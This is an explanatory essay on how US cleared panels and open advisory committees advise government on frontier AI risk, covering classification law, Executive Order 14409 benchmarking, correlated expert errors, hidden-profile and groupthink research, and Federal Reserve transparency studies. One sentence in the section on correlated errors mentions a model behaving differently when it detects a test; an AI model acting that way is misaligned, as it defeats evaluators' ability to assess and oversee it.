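# Classified and open expert advice on frontier AI risk

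## How cleared panels and open advisory committees work

Governments have long asked outside experts about technical dangers, and they now want such advice on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, two kinds of group can give it. A cleared-only body works mainly out of public view, and all its advisers or evaluators must hold security clearances. A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a stated level, given after a background investigation. An open advisory committee consists of outside advisers whose names, meetings and papers are public by default. The choice between them affects what facts the advisers can see, which experts can take part, and whether anyone else can check the advice.

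An agency may have to judge whether a new model would help an attacker break into bank or hospital networks. Some of the relevant facts are classified, such as which software flaws the government knows about and what foreign hackers can already do without the model. Others are in the developer's training records and internal test results. An adviser without the classified facts may mistake an existing danger for a new one, and one without the developer's facts may test the model badly and miss what it can do.

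On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told several departments to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. It also says that participating companies might face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial tests.

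### Classified information and clearances

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying most national security information. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, said in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the rules were still in force in August 2026. Officials choose among three levels based on the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

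Besides expected harm, classification requires that the information belong to one of eight categories, among them weapons systems, intelligence sources, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. A company's internal test results on an AI model, however alarming, are therefore not classified, because they ordinarily belong to the company. They are proprietary information, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons, and a Top Secret clearance gives nobody a right to see them. If a government agency runs the same tests on the same model, however, the agency has produced the results and may be able to classify them.

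To get a clearance, a person must pass a background investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016), both government employees and private contractors can qualify, but with limited exceptions they must be US citizens. That rule excludes the many AI researchers who are not.

A clearance makes its holder eligible to see classified material, but the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Under the White House's *Executive Order 12968*, someone who already has the information decides whether a prospective recipient requires it for an authorised government task. The agency that holds the information therefore has a large say in what an advisory panel sees, even when every member has a Top Secret clearance.

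Officials can further restrict classified material by placing it in a special access programme, a compartment with its own entry rules and a deliberately small list of readers. They can do this when they find that the threat to the material is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level will not protect it enough. Intelligence agencies divide much of their reporting into similar compartments. A cleared adviser outside a compartment may not know that it exists.

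Congress created a separate category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas the three ordinary classification levels rest on presidential orders (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Restricted Data covers information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". An AI company that asks its model hard questions about weapon design could therefore generate Restricted Data on its own computers, at least on the government's reading of the Act. No comparable rule applies to a company's findings about biology or hacking.

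### What the law asks of open committees

The main US law on outside advice is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, trace it to congressional worries that advisory committees had multiplied, followed no consistent rules, and could let private interests sway officials out of public view. The Act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Agencies reported 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023, and statutes required 58 percent of them.

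The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024), requires a committee to have a charter on file before it can meet. The charter must state the committee's objectives, its duties, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. It goes to the agency and Congress, with a copy to the Library of Congress. A recent example is the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026). The board advises the Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The charter is public and shows that the department set aside about $6.6 million for the board's contracts and travel.

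The U.S. Code also requires a fair balance of viewpoints among members, suited to the committee's work. Agencies have some freedom in how they interpret this. According to the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Membership Balance Plan* (2026), the department does not normally appoint representative members, who speak for an outside group. The board's members serve as individual experts or as government employees. Such a board balances expertise and outlook without reserving seats for industry, labour or any other interest.

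The agency must then announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, usually 15 days ahead. The public may attend and file statements. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and its reports, drafts and working papers are open to inspection, except for what the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold. A federal officer must attend every meeting and can adjourn it. The committees' advice is not binding, and most committees lapse after two years unless the government renews them.

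This regime would ordinarily govern an open committee on AI. One such committee, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, exists at least on paper. NIST (2025), the Commerce Department's standards institute, publicly invited nominations for it in April 2025.

Agencies find FACA's paperwork slow and costly, and some scholars argue that open meetings discourage frank advice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. Congress left several ways to avoid open meetings, and these differ a lot in how much they keep from the public.

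### Taking advice out of public view

The mildest option is to close a meeting. The head of the agency must give reasons in writing, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The committee must still have a charter and a balanced membership, keep minutes and, normally, give advance notice of the meeting.

The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) shows what the public gets when a meeting is closed. The board planned to meet in Huntsville, Alabama, from May 12 to 14, 2026, to consider whether a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific should join the department's list of major test ranges. The notice gave the address, the agenda, the chair's name and the reason for closing all three days: classified material was "so intertwined with the unclassified material"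 that the board could not reasonably discuss them separately. Outsiders could still send written statements, which would become public.

Agencies can also close meetings on other grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. These include protecting trade secrets, so a FACA committee could in principle hear an AI company's confidential evidence in private.

A committee exempt from FACA does not have to publish a charter, notices or a list of members. The Act does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency sets up or uses. Since 2010, it has also not applied to committees of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director determines that national security prevents them from complying, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* record. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Intelligence Advisory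 Committees Identified* describes one disclosure, in which the director's office told Congress that seven outside committees were advising it.

In October 2026 the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If Clayton's office sets up a panel of outside experts for that work, he could exempt it from FACA with a single determination.

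Groups made up wholly of federal employees also fall outside FACA, whatever their subject. Few people would want public notice of every meeting between officials, but the exemption also lets an interagency group settle a technical question of great public importance without meeting any of FACA's requirements. Executive Order 14409 assigns the benchmarking to agency officials, so FACA does not apply to it unless they bring in an outside committee.

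Finally, an agency can buy advice. FACA applies to an outside group only if the government set it up or exercises what federal regulations call "actual management or control" over it. The Act therefore does not cover a panel that a company hired by the agency assembles and runs. In 2016 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend FACA to these panels and to subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, but the Senate had not acted on it by that October.

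In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objected that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside party to catch errors. It proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. Universities and non-profit companies run these centres under government contracts, and the centres' staff already work in secure facilities. This would give the NSA a second opinion, though not necessarily one the public could see. The centres also depend on the same department as the NSA for their money.

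### Four American examples

Much of the evidence on how closed and open advice perform comes from three organisations and one type of document.

JASON is a group of independent scientists, most of them professors with security clearances, that has spent part of each summer since 1960 on technical studies for defence, energy and intelligence agencies. A contractor administers the group, its members choose new members, and the agency that pays for a study decides whether to release it.

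The Defense Science Board, a group of department-appointed civilian experts, had advised the Pentagon on complex scientific and technical issues since 1956. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board (War Department, 2026). The merged board called the closed meeting in Huntsville.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency, in 1972 and closed it in 1995. Its staff wrote studies with the help of panels drawn from universities, industry and interest groups. The office published nearly all of its work, although a few studies drew on classified material.

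A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on a question. Agencies that disagree can record a dissent. Intelligence officers write the estimate for the president and other senior officials, and it stays classified unless the government decides to release some of it.

| | Who may take part | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Staff, outside experts and interested parties, most without clearances | Nearly all reports |
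| Defense Science Board and its successor | Experts whom the department appoints | Charter, members' names, meeting notices, some reports |
| JASON | Scientists whom existing members choose, most with clearances | Some reports, if the sponsor agrees |
| National Intelligence Estimate | Intelligence agencies | Usually nothing, occasionally the main judgments |

In these cases, the bodies that involve fewer people also tend to publish less, but the two don't have to go together. A government could have a small group of cleared people do the work and then publish most of what they wrote, or it could consult widely and not publish the resulting advice.

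### Four kinds of secrecy

A panel described as secret may be withholding its membership, its evidence, its debates or its findings, and it can withhold any one of these without the others. A trial jury, for example, hears evidence in open court and announces its verdict, but keeps its debate secret. The trade site ExecutiveGov could report new appointments to the Pentagon's new board and a total of 33 members, but outsiders could not hear what those members learned in Huntsville. A well-known public office can also withhold its findings. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, long known as CAISI, had stopped publishing its research.

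Each kind of secrecy creates a different problem. If the members' names are secret, outsiders cannot check for conflicts of interest or notice that every member trained in the same few places. If only the evidence is secret, outside experts can still test the published reasoning and compare the conclusion with what is publicly known. If the debate is secret, outsiders cannot tell how close the argument was unless members publish their dissents. Secret findings damage accountability most, because outsiders cannot tell whether the advice was good or whether the government followed it.

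Classification directly requires officials to protect only the classified evidence and any passage of a finding that would reveal it. Any further restriction is largely a choice, and the rules favour separating classified from unclassified material. The White House's 2009 order tells officials to put classified matter in an addendum, whenever practicable, if it makes up a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. Officials can decide against separation if they find that the two kinds of material cannot be separated, as the Pentagon's reasoning for Huntsville shows.

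In practice, many bodies are mixed, meaning that they use classified material but also have uncleared contributors, public findings or outside review. The Defense Science Board was mixed whenever it wrote an unclassified report from classified briefings, as was the Office of Technology Assessment in its few classified studies. The benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 is much closer to the work of a closed body. Government officials run the classified tests, and the only provision for openness is that the agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide how much outsiders see.

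## Why a small pool of experts can share the same errors

An agency that asks twelve experts instead of one benefits because some of their mistakes cancel out. If one overestimates a danger and another underestimates it, the average is closer to the truth. But averaging does not remove mistakes that all twelve make in the same direction. These correlated errors arise when advisers share sources, training or assumptions. Members of an advisory body open only to people with security clearances mostly hold the same citizenship, have passed the same kind of investigation and read many of the same restricted reports, so their errors are likely to be more correlated than those of a wider pool.

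### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose an agency asks n experts to estimate a quantity, such as how many weeks of work a new AI model would save a team of hackers, and averages their answers. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error. Every expert's errors average zero over many questions and have variance s², the average squared error. The correlation between any two experts' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the experts make the same error.

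The variance of the summed errors has two parts: n individual variances of s², and a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different experts. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so that:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Each expert's error can be treated as the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance rs², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)s². As the panel grows, averaging shrinks the private part's contribution, (1 − r)s²/n, towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged.

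With k independent experts, the variance of the average would be s²/k. Setting that equal to the expression above gives the effective number of independent experts:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

No matter how many experts the agency adds, k never exceeds 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived similar limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that dependence between the sources could cause a very large loss of precision, and that each extra source could soon add almost nothing.

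If we assume that the errors of twelve cleared experts have a correlation of 0.5, the twelve count as about 1.8 independent experts. Twelve experts from a wider pool, with an assumed correlation of 0.2, count as about 3.8. Adding more cleared experts would never bring the first panel above 2, but three people from the wider pool would already count as more than 2.

Classified information can make the cleared panel as accurate as the open one if it cuts each cleared member's error variance by about half, which makes the typical error about 30 percent smaller. On some questions, it could easily reduce error by far more, as when a secret report shows that a foreign service already has a certain hacking tool. On others, such as why a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the secret files may contain nothing useful.

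The answer depends heavily on r. If r were 0.3 for the cleared panel, a cut of about a quarter would be enough. Measuring r properly would require a long record of past judgments by the same experts on questions whose answers are now known. The wider pool could also be less varied than the example assumes, since many AI researchers trained in the same few places and read the same papers.

The model's most important omission is a bias shared by all members of a panel, which it rules out by assuming that errors average zero. If all members lean the same way by an amount b on every question, the panel's average squared error is b² plus the variance, and neither adding members nor lowering r reduces b². Either panel could have such a bias. People who read threat reports all day may come to overestimate threats, while outsiders may all overlook a capability that the government has kept secret.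 In the example, a shared bias of about half of s would eliminate the wider pool's advantage if only that pool had it.

The model also assumes that all experts are equally good and submit numbers without talking to each other. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine opinions when experts depend on some of the same information, as members of a cleared panel usually do. Twelve people who read the same intelligence report each form their own interpretation, but they all rely on the same evidence.

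### Facts that stay with one member

If cleared members each knew different secrets, they would have more evidence between them, and their errors should be less correlated. This helps only if they tell each other what they know. Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone has favour a worse option and the facts favouring the best one are scattered among individual members.

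*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a simple case. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts support A and four support B, all equally convincing. All three people know the four facts for B and the same one fact for A. The other six are split among them, two each. Each person therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B, although together they know all seven facts for A.

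Stasser and Titus had 228 psychology students read about three invented candidates for student president, then meet in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In 18 of the groups, every member read everything, and 83 percent of these groups chose A. In the other 38, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, and 18 percent of these groups chose A. The instructions had warned all the students that other group members might have information they lacked.

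Stasser and Titus suggest that this happens because people argue for what they already prefer, and because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know (again an assumed number), a fact known to all four will come up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one.

Disagreement did not help, although the researchers had expected it to. In some groups they arranged the facts so that half the members would lean towards B and half towards C, hoping the argument would bring out A's merits. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had started with at least two members who already favoured A.

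Later experiments mostly agree. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose information was scattered among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the same meta-analysis, the share of the scattered facts that a group brought up correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The share of the discussion spent on those facts correlated more weakly, at 0.25. A separate meta-analysis of 4,795 groups, summarised in The Psychologist, found that groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew.

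Faulty memory is one reason groups make poor decisions. In an experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups had a financial incentive to choose well but still usually picked the worse option, mainly because members misremembered what they had read. Other members tended to correct mistakes about facts they all knew, but they could not correct mistakes about facts that only the speaker had seen. A panel that can consult its papers during discussion should make fewer of these mistakes. Memory explains only part of the problem, however. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even if members shared every fact, because people judge new facts by whether they fit the preference they started with.

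Several changes in procedure have improved group decisions in at least some experiments. Groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences found the best option 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for groups that stated their preferences first. Telling everyone which subject each member knew about also improved decisions.

A cleared panel can easily discuss facts before its members state their preferences, but it is harder to tell everyone which member knows what. The students were free to say anything, whereas the need-to-know rule can stop a cleared adviser from sharing a secret even with a colleague on the same panel. The clearance system can therefore create hidden profiles and forbid the conversation that would solve them. An open committee has hidden profiles too, but the missing facts are in government or company files that no member has seen.

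### Groupthink

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis described a different failure, in which members have doubts but keep them to themselves. He used the term for cases where a cohesive group's drive to agree overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles. President Kennedy had approved the plan with a small circle of very able advisers.

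*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) lists the conditions that Janis thought produced groupthink. The group must be at least moderately cohesive. The risk grows if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical way of working, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also increases the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

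Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, censor themselves and take silence for agreement. Some become "mindguards", Janis's term for members who keep unwelcome information from the group. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but hardly spoke up at the meetings. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the circle who had found out about the plan.

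To counter this, Janis recommended that the leader not state a preference at the start and ask every member to voice objections. A second group should work on the same question separately. Members should discuss the question with trusted colleagues outside the group, outside experts should come in to challenge them, and at each meeting someone should play devil's advocate against the favoured view. A cleared-only body can do most of this, but its members can consult only outsiders who have clearances and a need to know, and those outsiders may well come from the same pool.

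The theory of groupthink became famous long before researchers tested it much. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found only eleven laboratory studies. In one of the earliest, Flowers (1977) formed some groups from friends and others from strangers, and trained their leaders to be either directive or open. The groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and brought up more facts. It made no difference whether the members were friends, and Flowers suggested revising the theory to "eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

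In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues used published accounts to rate how groups had worked in ten government decisions, seven of which Janis had classified. They compared the ratings with a profile of an ideal groupthink case, and the results supported all seven of Janis's classifications. Faults in a group's structure and procedure were strongly linked to a drive for agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to it. However, the accounts were written after the outcomes were known, and a writer who knows that a plan failed may notice suppressed doubts more readily.

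The table sets out how each condition fared in the studies that Esser reviewed.

| Janis's condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak or no link | Little support |
| Leader who pushes an answer | Among the best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
| No methodical procedure | Some support | Support in three of four studies |
| Isolation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, mixed results |
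| Similar members | Among the best predictors | Untested |
| Stress | Weak or no link | Few studies, some harmful effects |

Isolation and similarity are the conditions that clearance rules do most to create, but the evidence on them is thinner than the table may suggest. Their rating as good predictors comes from McCauley's study of eight decisions, all taken from Janis's own cases. In the one laboratory study of isolation, by Moorhead and Montanari, isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would expect. But they also felt more vulnerable than other groups and consulted experts more often, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

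Later work has been more critical of the theory as a whole. Aldag describes a 2000 experiment in which Park tested 23 of its predictions. The results supported two and significantly contradicted seven. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, concluded that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Aldag accepts that groups can be too eager to agree, but points out that psychologists knew this well before Janis.

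There is decent evidence that a domineering leader and sloppy procedure make a group's decisions worse, but little evidence that friendly, close-knit groups are dangerous or that the eight symptoms of groupthink form a syndrome. This matters when an official inquiry uses the word "groupthink", as a Senate committee did about the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. People who had read the same misleading reports would also have agreed, and Janis's remedies would have done little to help them.

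Holding members accountable for their decisions may help. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had groups play prison administrators during a riot and told some groups they would be accountable for the outcome. These groups found it harder to agree, took fewer risks and made better decisions. But Nicholson and colleagues report that when other researchers made groups accountable to an outside audience in a hidden-profile task, the groups did not share more information or choose better.

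### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is perhaps the easiest of Janis's remedies for a closed panel to adopt, because it requires no outsider. Researchers can test whether an appointed critic is as effective as a sincere one by giving both the same script. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and read identical objections from a person called B. Some believed that B was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

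Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The group either did not know the advocate's real view, knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate disagreed with it. People who heard the real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who heard any of the three advocates. Even an advocate who believed the assigned position was less effective, so the weakness seems to be in the role itself and not just in insincerity. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

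A dissent researcher said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. The researcher said a real dissenter helps even when wrong, because a majority's power comes from being unanimous and one open objection frees others to think for themselves.

Appointed critics may still be better than none. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that simply talked. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The researchers warned that the gain in decision quality might shrink where the facts are more deeply hidden. Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocacy with a real dissenter, while Waddell and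 colleagues compared it with ordinary discussion, so both results can be right.

When a government chooses advisers, who is on the panel matters more than what roles they are given. If everyone who seriously disputes the prevailing view of a model's dangers lacks a security clearance, an agency can order a cleared member to argue their case, but it will probably learn less than it would from someone who actually holds that view. Cleared people do disagree with each other, and an open committee can also fill up with people who agree.

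### From students to cleared specialists

Most of these experiments used students who had just met, had about an hour, and would never see the consequences of their choice. Cleared advisers know their subject, have weeks or months, and often work together for years. One might expect people with that experience to pool the facts they each hold.

Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, tested the idea on 141 paid professional board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In groups of three, they chose a manager from three candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses, but the information each member received made the best candidate look worse than the others. Only about a fifth of the 47 groups chose the best candidate, much the same share as among the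 students in 1985. The board members were still satisfied with how they had decided.

Half of the groups also followed a set procedure, in which either each member argued for one candidate or the group listed pros and cons. Members of these groups felt they had weighed the arguments more thoroughly, but they chose no better. A panel's confidence in its methods is therefore poor evidence that they work.

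The board members were strangers judging invented candidates in a single session. A standing panel may do better. Aldag cites work by Leana suggesting that members of long-established groups are secure enough to challenge each other. But years of working together may give people the same assumptions, which would raise r.

The kind of question probably matters more than the kind of person. Stasser and Titus limited their account to matters of judgment, where no agreed method leads to a clearly correct answer. A panel that wants to know whether a model can break into a particular test network can run the model, and one member with the right result should be able to convince the rest. No such test exists for how much danger the next generation of models will bring, so the student experiments are a closer guide to how a panel would handle that question.

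## What publicity does to debate, and what secrecy does to trust

Most people in those experiments had little reputation at stake, since nobody outside the room would learn what they had said. Experts on an open advisory committee have much more at stake. If an AI researcher tells a public meeting that a model is probably harmless and then changes position after hearing a colleague, employers, rivals and journalists can see the change. To avoid that, the researcher may defend the first answer or not mention a tentative worry. That pressure is the best argument for closed debate, and it exists even where nothing is classified.

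In 1993, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that members of the rate-setting committee often tried out new ideas and dropped many of them. He thought they could not do this if "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon become public (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). War on the Rocks similarly argues that foreign policy advisers may be more willing to tell leaders unwelcome truths in private.

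Publicity could also improve advice, because people who expect an audience may prepare more carefully. Economists call this the discipline effect. Theory alone is not enough to determine whether this effect outweighs the loss of candour.

### A test with two-person committees

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee of two people who must keep a policy or replace it. Replacement requires both votes, and each option is equally likely to be the right one. Each member is either an expert, who knows the answer, or a novice, whose private hint is right only slightly more often than not. Members know which they are, but the person they work for does not, and each member wants only to look like an expert. The members tell each other which option their information favours, discuss how good that information is, and then vote, after which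 everyone learns the right answer.

If the employer sees only the joint decision, the two members share the credit or the blame. A novice therefore has good reason to admit ignorance and follow an expert, and two novices who disagree toss a coin. If the employer also sees the discussion and the votes, admitting ignorance hurts a member's reputation, and so does changing one's mind, since an expert would never need to. One would therefore expect novices to vote for their first answer even when they have come to think it wrong.

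Let q be the chance that a member is an expert and σ the chance that a novice's hint is right. With only the decision visible, the committee can go wrong only if both members are novices, which has probability (1 − q)². Two novices are both wrong with probability (1 − σ)². They disagree with probability 2σ(1 − σ), and the coin then gives the wrong answer half the time. Adding these gives:

chance of error = (1 − q)²[(1 − σ)² + σ(1 − σ)] = (1 − q)²(1 − σ)

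When everything is visible, each member votes on their own information and is right with probability p = q + (1 − q)σ. If the policy should be replaced, the committee needs two correct votes, so it errs with probability 1 − p². If the policy should be kept, the committee errs only when both members vote wrongly, which has probability (1 − p)². Public debate should therefore make the committee miss more needed changes but make fewer unneeded ones.

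Fehrler and Hughes tested this on 132 students in Zurich, with q at 0.25 and σ at 0.55. In each of 20 rounds, two students voted on the colour of a hidden jar while a third observed. A well-informed voter received a ball of the jar's colour. The others received a ball drawn from the jar, in which 11 of the 20 balls were that colour. The two voters could chat for 90 seconds. Their pay depended entirely on how likely the observer thought they were to be well informed. Blue was the status quo, so the committee chose red only if both voted for it.

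The table gives the percentage of wrong decisions, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| What the observer saw | Status quo was right | Change was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decision only | 28.3 (25.3) | 25.8 (25.3) | 27.0 (25.3) |
| Decision and each vote | 15.5 (25.3) | 46.1 (25.3) | 30.8 (25.3) |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8 (11.4) | 50.7 (56.1) | 33.3 (33.8) |

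The chats show why. When the observer saw only the decision, 92 percent of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost nobody lied. When the observer could also read the chat, only half mentioned it. Four-fifths of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. Poorly informed voters always gave way to a partner who disagreed and claimed to be well informed when the chat was private, but did so less than half the time when the observer could read it.

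The study's title is stronger than its overall result. The gap between 27.0 and 33.3 percent is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The shift in the kind of mistake is much clearer. If a panel had to be unanimous to call an AI model dangerous, this evidence suggests that public debate would lead the panel to miss more dangers and raise fewer false alarms. The effect would be reversed if the panel had to be unanimous to call a model safe.

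The middle row surprised the researchers, who had expected committees to do as well as they did under secrecy if their discussion was private. But private discussion gave little protection when the observer could see how each member had voted, and 19 percent of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour of their ball, apparently to stand out as the one who had been right.

Real advisers presumably also care about getting the answer right, which earned these voters nothing. More importantly for classified advice, even the most secretive committees in the experiment had to reveal their decision, and the observer then learned whether it was correct. Members were honest with each other because a joint mistake would hurt them both. A cleared panel whose findings stay secret lacks that incentive, at least towards the public. The experiment therefore supports private debate followed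 by a public finding, but not keeping the finding secret.

Concern for reputation can also distort a closed committee's decision if outsiders never find out whether it was right. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, consider three experts who should recommend a change only if all three favour it. Capable experts tend to see the same truth, so outsiders take agreement as a sign of competence. A recommendation to change implies that everyone agreed, whereas keeping the status quo may conceal a split, so members who care enough about looking competent will sometimes recommend a change with only two in favour. Outsiders reading a closed panel's confident consensus report on AI risk could not tell whether this had happened.

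### The Federal Reserve transcripts

Researchers have an unusually good record of how the Federal Open Market Committee, the expert body that sets US interest rates, debated before and after its debates became public. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and twelve presidents of regional reserve banks, and they meet eight times a year. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did reuse them, but only after typing up the conversations, and they kept copies.

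Most members learned of these transcripts in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year lag. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, which members had expected since late 1993. The change was a surprise and was unrelated to the quality of the committee's debate, so it makes a fairly clean natural experiment.

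Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member spoke in favour of Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members with a vote disagreed aloud 11.8 percent of the time and those without one 19.3 percent. (The article originally gave 28 and 34 percent, which Meade later corrected.) Only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents, so some members argued against Greenspan and then voted with him.

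*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used such records to compare debate before and after the change, and found that members became less willing to voice dissent. An earlier working paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported the same effect for both the current interest rate and the committee's stated leaning on future rates.

Swank and colleagues used Meade's data to count how often voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposal. They did so 48 times out of 325 in the 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992, and 27 times out of 320 in the 32 meetings from 1994 to 1997. The governors' objections fell from 17 to 5, and the regional presidents' from 31 to 22.

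Swank and colleagues think some of the real debate moved elsewhere, as Greenspan had told Congress it would. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the governors met the day before the committee did and had "a much truer give-and-take" there than in the formal meeting. The regional presidents did not attend, which fits the steeper fall in objections among governors. But Meyer joined after 1993, so he could not compare these meetings with earlier practice. Private meetings are also unlikely to explain the whole change, because Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the presidents.

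Hansen and colleagues used software to sort the committee's words into 40 topics, and compared how each of the 19 members serving in 1993 spoke in the four years before and the four years after. They looked separately at two parts of each meeting, the members' prepared statements on the economy and their later responses to Greenspan's proposal on interest rates.

In the discussion of interest rates, members used 30 percent more words after the change but spoke up 16 percent less often and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They also cited 45 percent more numbers, and 53 percent more in the discussion of the economy. This looks like a move from conversation to prepared speeches, though some of it may have other causes. The Federal Reserve began to edit transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interjections, and the economy was changing too. On average, the researchers'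 measure of dissenting language in the interest-rate discussion did not change significantly, although openly stated disagreement fell.

To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers have more to prove. Relative to veterans, newcomers after 1993 used more figures and covered more topics when discussing the economy. When discussing interest rates, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made them better prepared and more deferential.

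The researchers then measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers gained influence, particularly over what Greenspan talked about. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is plausible, but a member can influence what others discuss without improving the decision.

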